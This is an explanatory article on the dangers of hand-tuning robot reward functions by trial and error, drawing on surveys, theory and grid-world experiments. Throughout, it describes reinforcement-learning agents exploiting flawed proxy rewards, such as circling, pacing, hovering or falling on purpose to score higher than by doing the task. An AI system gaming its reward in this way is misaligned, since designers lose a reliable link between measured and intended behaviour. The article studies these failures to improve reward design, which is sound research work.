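# Dangers of tuning robot reward functions by trial and error

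## How reward functions for robots are written and tuned

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a robot by trying actions, usually in a simulator first, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever earns a higher reward. The reward is a number calculated by a rule, the reward function, from the robot's current state and latest action. An engineer usually writes this rule by hand. The first version rarely works, so after training a robot on it and looking at the result, the engineer changes the rule and trains again. Researchers call this loop reward tuning, or trial-and-error reward design.

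Most of the dangers of tuning by trial and error arise because a single reward function has to both describe the task and make it learnable, and the engineer keeps adjusting it until the behaviour looks right.

### Picking up a cube

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* contains a public simulation in which a robot arm has to pick up a small cube from a table and hold it still at a target point. Each attempt lasts at most 50 time steps and succeeds when the cube is within 2.5 centimetres of the target and the arm is nearly motionless.

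At every time step the program receives the state (joint positions, the location of the cube, the location of the target) and chooses an action, which is a command to the motors. The rule by which it chooses is the policy, and training consists of changing the policy. One whole attempt, written out as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

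G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. A reward 40 steps away counts for about 67% of its undiscounted value when γ = 0.99, but only about 1.5% when γ = 0.9. At the lower value, a lift that comes late in the attempt adds almost nothing to the return.

The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return over many attempts, since the cube starts in a different place each time. The engineer, however, cares about the true task metric, which is whether the cube ends up at the target. The algorithm improves this metric only to the extent that the reward function tracks it.

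### The reward as a weighted sum

Engineers commonly build a reward by adding up several terms, each with a weight. For the cube it might look like this:

reward = w₁ · reach + w₂ · lift + w₃ · hold − w₄ · energy − w₅ · jerk

Reach measures how close the gripper is to the cube. Lift is 1 while the cube is off the table, and hold is 1 while it rests at the target. Energy is what the motors consume. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and engineers penalise it because jerky motion strains the machine. Engineers build rewards for walking robots in the same way. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a standard simulated walker whose reward combines terms for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for control effort.

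The table below compares two trajectories. In one, the arm picks up the cube and holds it. In the other, the gripper moves next to the cube and stays there. The figures are invented for illustration. Each term lies between 0 and 1 at every step, and the table shows its sum over 50 steps, with a discount factor of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Lifting the cube | Hovering beside it |
|---|---|---|
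| Reach | 40 | 40 |
| Lift | 30 | 0 |
| Hold | 20 | 0 |
| Energy | 30 | 5 |
| Jerk | 10 | 2 |
| Return with all weights at 1 | 50 | 33 |
| Return with the energy weight at 2 | 20 | 28 |

With equal weights, lifting scores 17 points more than hovering, but doubling the energy weight puts hovering ahead by 8. The order flips at an energy weight of 1.68, a value that doesn't stand out in the formula. An engineer who doubled the weight to save power would probably think of it as correcting the robot's style, but the robot would now score higher for doing nothing useful than for doing the job.

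Real weights are harder to choose than these, because the terms rarely share a scale. A distance in metres and an energy in joules can differ numerically by a factor of a thousand, whichever matters more. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, to test weight-tuning partly because its default weights differ so much in scale that equal weights do not work. The same paper cites earlier research showing that people find as few as four weights surprisingly difficult to tune, even in a tabular domain, which is a world small enough to list every state.

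### Why engineers do not simply reward success

The obvious way to avoid tuning the weights is to drop them and reward the robot only when it succeeds. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend something close to this in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, where they say the reward should convey what the designer wants but not how to get it. Such a reward is usually sparse, meaning it is zero except at rare events.

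An untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. If random motion lifts the cube once in 100,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 50 steps, the program runs for an average of five million steps before it receives a reward. Until then, every trajectory has a return of zero, so the algorithm cannot rank a near miss above a swing at the ceiling.

A dense reward gives informative values at most steps. ManiSkill's reaching term is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. The term is about 0.01 at 50 centimetres, 0.24 at 20 centimetres, 0.54 at 10 centimetres and 0.90 at 2 centimetres. A chance movement that halves the distance from 20 to 10 centimetres more than doubles the reward, so the algorithm can reinforce that movement. Further terms reward a grasp, then closeness to the target (counted only while the gripper holds the cube), then stillness once the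 cube is in place. Full success sets the reward to 5.

The simulation package robosuite includes a cube-lifting task with a sparse and a dense version of the reward. The sparse reward is 2.25 when the cube is off the table and zero otherwise. The dense reward gives up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. An arm that hovers perfectly but never closes its fingers can therefore collect 1 of a possible 2.25 points at every step under the dense reward, but zero under the sparse one. The extra terms reflect a designer's idea of how to do the task, and a policy can earn them without lifting the cube.

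In a set of graduate lecture notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) recommends dense progress rewards where successes are rare, but warns that every term creates an incentive, so a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can produce high returns without success. Lee advises tracking success and each reward component separately rather than relying on the total. In a footnote to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that even Sutton and Barto break their own rule in one example, where they add a bonus to the reward to encourage exploration.

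### The tuning loop, and how common it is

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had all designed a reward function within the past year. They came from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American research universities, and half had most recently written a reward for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had used trial and error to refine their latest reward, though respondents could name several methods.

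The engineer begins by proposing a reward. Fifteen of the respondents started with a function someone else had written, and fifteen relied on intuition about how the robot would learn. Only ten started from a performance objective for the task.

The engineer then trains a policy using a fixed learning algorithm, settings (including the discount factor) and environment, which together make up the learning context. Training can take minutes for a toy problem and far longer for a robot, so engineers are tempted to cut it short while comparing candidate reward functions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that designers typically choose a reward function based on shorter training runs than they later use with it.

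Next, the engineer checks the reward function. Eighteen respondents looked at the robot's behaviour after training, twelve looked during training, and fifteen plotted some performance measure over time. Two scored example trajectories, as in the table above. This needs no training and would have revealed the problem with the energy weight in a minute.

Engineers revise the reward in response to the results they see. Thirteen respondents had changed the reward because performance had levelled off too low, and seven because the robot was exploiting a loophole. Eleven had responded to a plateau by changing the algorithm or its settings instead. An engineer who changes the reward to get past a plateau is rewriting the description of the task, although the task itself has not changed.

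The engineer stops tuning when satisfied. The loop has no fixed stopping rule, and the engineer may judge success by a formal metric or simply by impression.

The same practice appears in the driving literature. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and wrote to the researchers behind ten of them for details. The teams behind eight papers described how they had arrived at their reward, and all had used roughly the same method. They set up a linear reward (a weighted sum), then adjusted the weights or swapped terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

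These samples are small and not random. What eight teams did, out of 19 publications, is not evidence of what the other eleven did, and a survey conducted through two companies and two universities may miss large parts of industrial robotics. But 22 in 24 is high enough that the practice would still look normal if the true rate were much lower. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) records a nickname for it, "graduate student descent", in a footnote to its description of the loop. That paper studies systems in which a language model proposes and revises the rewards. These rewards are also mostly weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

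### The reward design problem

What is all this tuning a search for? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the question a precise form. Fix a learner A, a set of reward functions to choose from, a distribution of environments and a true task metric M (they call it fitness, since they had animals and evolution in mind). Each reward function R, given to the learner in an environment, leads to some course of behaviour τ. The best reward function is the one with the highest expected metric:

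R* = arg max over R of E[ M(τ) ], where τ is the behaviour that learner A produces when trained on R

In this formula, the reward R is only an input to the learner A, and the score depends only on the metric M. R need not equal or even resemble M. Because the definition includes A, the best reward can differ between learners.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated animal gains a point of fitness for each time step it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty. A computer search through 3,240 reward functions found that the best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and positive values for being fed. The 0.04 gap between the first two values slightly rewarded drinking, and it made a large difference. A reward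 function that gave points only for not being hungry did very poorly. But when a reward function valued not being thirsty too highly, the animal drank enough but did not eat often enough.

A reward function both specifies the task and helps a particular learner achieve it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) separated these roles experimentally by keeping the designer's goal fixed as one reward function and letting the learner train on another. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm and could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. When the worm was farther away than that, the designer's goal (worms eaten) gave the bird no guidance. Adding a reward for actions it had not taken recently made it search systematically, which in some cases helped as much as two more steps of planning. At eight steps, the bird could plan all the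 way to any worm, and the added reward no longer gave it an advantage.

In a second experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating worms, it ate about 0.00001 worms per step, fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird moving at random. With the best reward that the search found, it ate 0.0745 per step. That reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, so it would be a badly wrong description of what the designer wanted.

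These experiments used toy worlds, where the researchers could compute the metric exactly and use a computer to search for rewards. An engineer with a real robot arm tries only a handful of rewards and may have no agreed metric for scoring them. Still, the experiments show why tuning is both tempting and risky. A well-chosen dense reward can help a limited learner succeed where it would otherwise fail. But in the ordinary weighted sum, the same few weights both guide learning and describe the task, so an engineer who raises the reach weight to get learning started also unintentionally changes the task description.

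One answer is to keep two reward functions, one that specifies the task and one used for training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) starts from the first and designs the second. One property the training reward should have is invariance, meaning that it leaves the best policies for the task unchanged. Knox and colleagues make a similar distinction for tuning by hand, which they accept only when the engineer is adjusting a training aid that is separate from the true reward, or when watching the robot has changed the engineer's mind about what the task is. Otherwise, they argue, the engineer is changing the problem to suit a candidate solution.

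### What can go wrong

A tuned reward can fail by *overfitting*. Booth and colleagues borrow the term from the rest of machine learning, where it describes a model that does well on its training data and badly elsewhere. A reward R₁ is overfit to the learning contexts D₁ in which the engineer tuned it if some other reward R₂ exists for which

E[M | R₁, D₁] > E[M | R₂, D₁], but E[M | R₁, D] < E[M | R₂, D],

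where D is the wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. Their experiments show that this happens in practice. An overfit reward need not misdescribe the task. The cube reward might have exactly the right best policy and still suit one algorithm so closely that another algorithm, trained on it, never learns to close the gripper.

A reward is an *invalid task specification* if the best possible policy for it is not a best policy for the true task metric. This fault is in the reward itself, so changing the algorithm can't fix it. If every way of lifting the cube took as much energy as the run in the table, the reward with the doubled energy weight would be invalid, and a better learner would only settle more reliably into hovering. A poor learner can hide the fault. If it happens to learn lifting early and never finds that hovering earns more reward, the engineer may be satisfied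 with the weights.

Some policies also have *flaws that the designer's tests do not show*, because the defects do not appear in the runs the engineer happens to watch. Knox and colleagues describe how added guidance can speed up learning, which looks like progress, while lowering the best performance the robot can reach. They found no blatantly catastrophic loophole in the driving papers, and they think tuning may be the reason, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles to collect reward would have changed the reward. A loophole that makes every run slightly worse but never looks absurd is much more likely to survive the same inspection.

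## Theory: how changing a reward can change the task

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward for about half of each lap, while it headed towards the goal, and losing nothing for the rest.

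The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the passage in which the two researchers acknowledge that their own reward function gave reward for the circling. They had added a reward for behaviour they thought would help, a technique called reward shaping, and the addition had changed which behaviour was best.

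### Why going in circles pays

The same thing happens on a straight line, where the arithmetic is easy. A robot stands five steps from a goal. It gets +1 for each step closer, 0 for each step away and 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.99. If the robot walks straight to the goal, its return is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ · (1 + 10) ≈ 14.5

If it steps forward, steps back and carries on like that for ever, it collects 1 at every second step:

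1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

So the best policy never arrives. (The very best one walks to the last position before the goal and goes back and forth there, for a return of about 51.7.)

In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses nearly the same reward to show how to work out the task from the return. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps the robot takes towards the goal. The task is therefore to take as many of these steps as possible, and reaching the goal prevents the robot from taking more. If the robot instead loses 1 at every step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, and the task is to get there fast.

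An obvious fix is to make the prize at the goal bigger. With a discount factor of 0.99, any prize above about 49 makes walking to the goal the best policy. At 0.999, the prize has to exceed about 499. At 0.9, the original prize of 10 is already enough, since walking earns 10.7 and looping only 5.3. An engineer could therefore tune this reward at 0.9 and see the robot walk to the goal every time. If the engineer then raised the discount factor because the next task takes longer, the best policy could become pacing up and down, even though the reward function had not changed.

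The fault also has a mild form. At 0.99, a robot that takes one step forward and one step back before setting off earns 15.2 instead of 14.5. It still reaches the goal, but two steps late.

### Potential-based shaping

The bicycle's reward paid for progress and charged nothing for retreat, so charging for retreat looks like the cure. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much to charge. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

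F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same goes for the two terms in γ²Φ(s₂). Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) is left. After T steps, by the same cancelling, the total is

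γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed bounds, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, which the robot's actions can't affect. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policies for the shaped reward are also the best for the original one. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the physics of the environment, so the designer doesn't need to know the physics exactly.

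For the robot on the line, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 now earns 1.04, and the step back loses 0.95. The table compares the two ways of rewarding progress, both with a prize of 10 at the goal.

| Behaviour | Return with +1 per step closer | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Go back and forth for ever | 50.3 | 5.0 |
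| Stand still for ever | 0 | 5.0 |

In the right-hand column, shaping adds exactly 5 to each row, so the prize determines the order. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop can earn a lot of shaping reward, contrary to a common reading of the theorem. But no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping, because that total is the same for every policy.

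The whole ranking of policies stays the same, not just the top of it, so a nearly best policy also stays nearly best. An engineer who changes only Φ between training runs can therefore tune the reward as many times as they like without changing the task.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition that preserves the best policies without further assumptions about the environment. As Bahrpeyma explains, this means that for any other form of bonus, there is some environment in which it fails to preserve them. It may still preserve them in an engineer's environment, but showing this requires an argument about the particular robot, and a hand-tuned weighted sum rarely comes with one.

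### What the guarantee does not cover

A good potential can still leave the robot learning slowly. Many learning algorithms estimate the return that will follow each state and action, and these estimates need starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose starting estimates are higher by Φ. This kind of shaping therefore acts as a set of initial guesses, which may help or hinder learning and which experience can later correct.

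In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested reward shaping in a 25-by-25 grid. They set each cell's potential to the exact return that the best policy would earn from there, which is the best possible state-based hint. Three learners had the same best policies but different initial estimates. The learner whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps.

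Müller and Kudenko also discuss a problem with smoothly varying potentials, which matters for robots because they move in small increments. If Φ is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward, even though the step is in the right direction. If the potential is ManiSkill's reaching term from the cube task, 1 − tanh(5d), and γ = 0.99, a gripper 10 centimetres from the cube has to move about 1.4 millimetres closer in a single time step to earn a positive shaping reward. This can make a slower, more careful approach seem worse than it is at first, although the shaping puts it at no disadvantage in the total reward.

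The guarantee can fail altogether when runs end. The proof relied on γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishing, and in a run of 50 steps it doesn't. Suppose the potential for the robot on the line is 0 at the start and rises by 4 with each step, reaching 16 at the last position before the goal. The engineer sets Φ to zero at the goal but forgets that every run also stops after 20 steps. The only task reward is the prize of 10. Walking to the goal earns 9.6 in total. Walking to the last position and waiting there until the run stops earns 0.99²⁰ · 16, or about 13.1, so the best policy is now to stop one step short of the goal.

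Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed fixing this by setting the potential to zero in every state where a run ends. Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes runs that end only because time is up. In the example, the loitering robot would then lose its 16 points on the last step. The line of code that does this is easy to leave out, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that training is commonly split into runs of limited length. However, Müller and Kudenko warn that when the last step takes away a large potential all at once, the learner can spend its early training either avoiding every way of ending a run, including reaching the goal, or rushing into whichever ending it has already found.

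Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies of the reward the engineer began with, so it can't correct a reward that describes the wrong task. Knox observes that in practice most problems have just one reward function, which is already shaped. The theorem doesn't help in those cases because there is no unshaped original whose best policies could be preserved.

### Ending the run early

When runs can end early, a reward can also favor unintended behavior without any shaping. For example, a walking robot might receive −0.5 at every step for the energy it uses and −10 for a fall, which ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the energy penalties over an endless run add up to −0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = −50, while falling at once gives −10. Unless the other reward terms for walking add up to more than 40 after discounting, the best policy is to fall at once.

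The trap can also depend on how far the robot starts from its goal. Suppose reaching the goal ends the run, and so stops the penalties, but earns no reward. Walking to a goal 20 steps away incurs a penalty of about 9.1, which is slightly better than falling. For a goal 30 steps away, the penalty is about 13.0, which is worse than falling. The changeover comes between 22 and 23 steps. An engineer who always starts the robot within 20 steps of the goal will see it walk there if training goes well, and will have no reason to suspect the energy term.

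A bonus for every step on which the robot stays upright would discourage falling, but it could also discourage reaching the goal. A bonus of 0.6 turns the loss of 0.5 per step into a gain of 0.1, worth 10 over an endless run. Falling or reaching the goal would end these gains, so the best policy is to stay upright and never arrive.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the task, though people often assume it makes no difference. Knox states that it is harmless only if all possible runs from a given state have the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every return. If the robot can shorten or prolong a run, the constant gives it an incentive to do one or the other. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, gives a similar warning about bonuses that repeat at every step, since they can favour longer runs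 or a delayed ending. Giving a bonus only once, at a milestone, stops it from accumulating, but it can still change which of two runs has the higher return, because a one-off bonus is not generally a difference of potentials.

### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Most engineers do not have the true reward to begin with. They have a proxy reward, which agrees with the true objective only in part, and they would like to know whether training on it could make the robot worse at its job. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a precise question by treating the true objective as a second reward function. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its average return under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

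J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such two policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because a selection of rooms with a higher proxy reward is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

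Slightly wrong weights may or may not be harmless, and it is hard to tell which by intuition. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't, but policies may also act at random, choosing each action with some probability. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A partial proxy meets neither condition, so it is always hackable.

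A policy's average return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. These discounted frequencies make each policy a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The further a point lies in that direction, the higher the policy's return. Because a policy's action probabilities can vary continuously, the policies fill a solid region, and from a point inside it one can move a little way in any direction the region extends. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change to the policy therefore raises its return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

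The theorem still applies if the engineer ignores bad policies on the grounds that a competent learner won't end up with one. Skalse and colleagues note that the policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy return still include a solid region, which is why the theorem covers them. It also covers policies with only a little randomness.

Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between the policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two of the policies differ in what they visit. The proof gradually rotates the direction of the true reward until two policies that were about to swap places in the ranking score exactly the same. The resulting reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The result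 applies to the set of all policies without randomness in a finite environment, because that set is finite.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but the engineer's proxy may not be safe. The finite set of policies the theorem covers can also be very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the current proxy, and proves that the proxy is unhackable on that set. That guarantee covers only those two policies, and the learner passes through many others during training.

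*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition behind the negative result clearly too restrictive and proposes one based on correlation instead. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Under their definition, a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the learner is to find it. Their example is a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, so the proxy counts as hackable, although this is no cause for concern. The theorem still rules out choosing the weights so carefully that the proxy is simpler than the real objective yet safe under any amount of training. Skalse and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from limiting which policies are possible or how hard the learner optimises.

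### Goodhart's law, and why more training can hurt

Limiting optimisation would help if the damage came late in training, and geometry gives a reason to expect that it often does. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study the case where training on a proxy first improves the true return and then lowers it. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

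In an invented two-dimensional example, a robot divides its time among sweeping the floor, wiping tables and idling. The true reward is 1 for full-time sweeping and 0.5 for full-time wiping, while the proxy reward is 1 for full-time sweeping and 1.5 for full-time wiping. Before training, the robot spends 20% of its time sweeping and 20% wiping.

| Stage | Sweeping | Wiping | Proxy return | True return |
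|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Idle time used up | 44% | 56% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

At first the learner can raise the proxy reward by replacing idle time with both kinds of work, and the true return more than doubles. Once the idle time runs out, the learner can gain more proxy reward only by replacing sweeping with wiping, which lowers the true return each time. The proxy overvalues wiping relative to sweeping in both phases, but this error does little harm while there is still idle time to fill.

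The same reasoning applies to finite environments in general, where the region of possible policies has flat faces, like a cut gem. Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward (about 30 degrees in the table). If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the region, following the proxy uphill raises the true return until the path hits a face. The path then has to turn and run along the face, which may lower the true return. The same can happen at each further face, where the path turns again. A smaller angle makes a drop less likely but doesn't rule it out.

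One study measured how often the true return rises and then falls as a proxy reward is optimised harder. It used small artificial worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and random networks of states) with randomly drawn true rewards. For each, it built ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward and trained on every proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage can't be assumed to hold in robotics, since no engineer wrote these rewards and no robot had to learn from them, but the result shows that the effect doesn't depend on a specially chosen example.

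The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. An engineer who can put an upper limit θ on the angle should stop once the proxy return gained per unit of distance the policy moves drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the cleaning example, this threshold is about 0.89. The proxy gains 1.80 per unit of distance while there is idle time to use up and 0.35 afterwards, so the rule correctly stops training when the idle time runs out. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented the drop every time. However, it gave up on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall. The engineer also needs a reliable value for θ, because the rule may not prevent the drop if the real angle is larger.

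The true return can also fall suddenly. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which it collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so an engineer watching only the proxy would have seen steady improvement.

### Why tuning hides faults

Tuning by trial and error removes obvious faults. An engineer who sees a bicycle going in circles will soon change the reward that caused it. The problem is the less obvious faults, which trial and error can leave in place.

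An engineer who watches 20 runs has about one chance in a million of missing a fault that shows up in half of all runs, but about a 90% chance of missing one that shows up in one run out of 200. Several rounds of watching and correcting will remove nearly all the common faults but hardly any of the rare ones. A tuned robot behaves well in front of its designer partly because the designer kept changing the reward until it did. The same good behaviour from a reward that nobody had adjusted would be stronger evidence that the reward is right.

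Whether an engineer notices a fault depends on how they tune the reward. The robot that falls over when its goal is 30 steps away walks properly when the goal is 20 steps away, so an engineer who tests only nearby goals won't see the fault. The cleaning robot performs best in the middle of training and then gets worse. If the engineer compares rewards using short training runs and does a long run only with the best one, as Knox and colleagues suspect is typical, every trial may stop before the decline begins.

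A weak learning algorithm can hide an invalid task specification. If it never discovers that pacing earns more reward, the robot on the line may simply walk to its goal. Someone who later switches to a better algorithm will then see the robot do worse at the intended task, and might naturally blame the new algorithm.

Engineers fit even their corrections to what they saw. An engineer correcting the pacing robot at a discount factor of 0.99 might try prizes of 20, 30 and 40 without success, then find that 50 works and stop. A prize of 50 repairs the task at 0.99, but at 0.999 it is only about a tenth of what is needed. A search that stops at the first value that looks right will tend to end barely above the threshold, as this one did, and this is one way to produce an overfit reward.

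Some visible faults go uncorrected because they don't look like faults. The robot that takes one step forward and one step back before setting off reaches its goal on every run. An engineer might attribute the hesitation to imperfect learning and train the robot for longer, which would make it hesitate more consistently.

A loophole in a reward function can matter even if the policy trained on it works, because people reuse reward functions. Many of the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had started from someone else's reward function. Engineers also retrain robots when the hardware changes or a better algorithm comes out, and each time they rely on the reward to describe the task in conditions where nobody has tested it. The loophole seems harmless if the policy works, never learns again and only meets situations its designer tested, since the robot runs the policy and not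 the reward function.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results gives the probability that a hand-tuned reward is wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas a robot arm's joints move continuously. The geometric account assumes that a learner roughly follows the path of steepest improvement. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to do this approximately, but a neural network trained on noisy experience may stray from that path. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies, but robots seldom learn the best policy. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiment, every learner had the same reward, but whether it settled on a good policy in time depended on its starting estimates.

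A bigger gap is that the hackability theorem and the geometric account of Goodhart's law both assume a fixed proxy, whereas an engineer who tunes a reward keeps changing the proxy after watching the robot. Each correction contains some information about what the engineer wants, so tuning could well bring the proxy closer to the true reward even while it hides the remaining errors. The mathematics allows for tuned rewards that are nearly right and for ones that fail under a new algorithm. To find out which is more common, someone has to take rewards that did well in one learning context, train on them in others, and measure the true task metric.

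## Computer experiments: does a tuned reward work in another setting?

Booth and colleagues ran this test in a modified version of Hungry-Thirsty, the simulated world where Singh and colleagues had searched for the best reward. It is small enough that researchers can train thousands of policies in it.

### A hungry animal on a grid

Food and water are again in two corners of a grid, which now has 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells and some walls. Each run lasts 200 time steps, and at every step the animal moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The true task metric is still the number of steps on which the animal isn't hungry. Since the animal can't eat while thirsty, it has to eat until it gets thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back.

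The reward depends only on whether the animal is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. The true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1] for the states [hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]. An engineer might raise the second number to encourage drinking, or make the first two negative to punish hunger.

Booth and colleagues let each number take nine values from −1 to 1, which allows 6,561 combinations. They discarded rewards that value being only hungry at least as highly as both states without hunger, since these obviously teach the animal to stay at the water. They report that 5,196 rewards remained. (The rule as printed would leave 3,996, so the filter they actually ran may have been looser.)

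They trained Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated returns for every state and action, on each of these rewards. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. The learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts an estimate. They trained each combination ten separate times, for 2,000 runs each time.

Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN replaces the table of estimates with a network, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. These algorithms take minutes to train, so they used only 107 rewards, all written by experts in a separate study, and trained for 5,000 runs.

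The score is always the true metric summed over all of training, so a reward scores badly if the agent learns the right behaviour from it slowly, even if the final policy is excellent.

### When a reward counts as overfit

An overfit reward beats some alternative in the contexts where the engineer tuned it, but loses to that alternative across D, the wider range of contexts. Booth and colleagues' results include a clear example. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of 200, on which the animal wasn't hungry, with each entry averaged over 1,000 new trainings.

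| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A: [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49.0 | 26.9 |
| B: [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 43.7 | 38.3 |

Both rewards describe the task correctly. Each gives the same value to both hungry states, so the animal gains nothing by drinking unless it then eats. But A is better at the lower learning rate and B at the higher one. If D weights the two learning rates equally, B scores higher overall (41.0 to 38.0), and A is overfit to the lower rate.

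However, if the lower rate makes up more than about 68% of D, A performs better overall and isn't overfit. The definition depends on which range of contexts somebody cares about, and engineers rarely write that range down. It also treats contexts as drawn at random. Booth and colleagues note that this is a simplification, because an engineer is more likely to try new settings of the same algorithm next than to switch algorithms.

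### Do the rankings agree?

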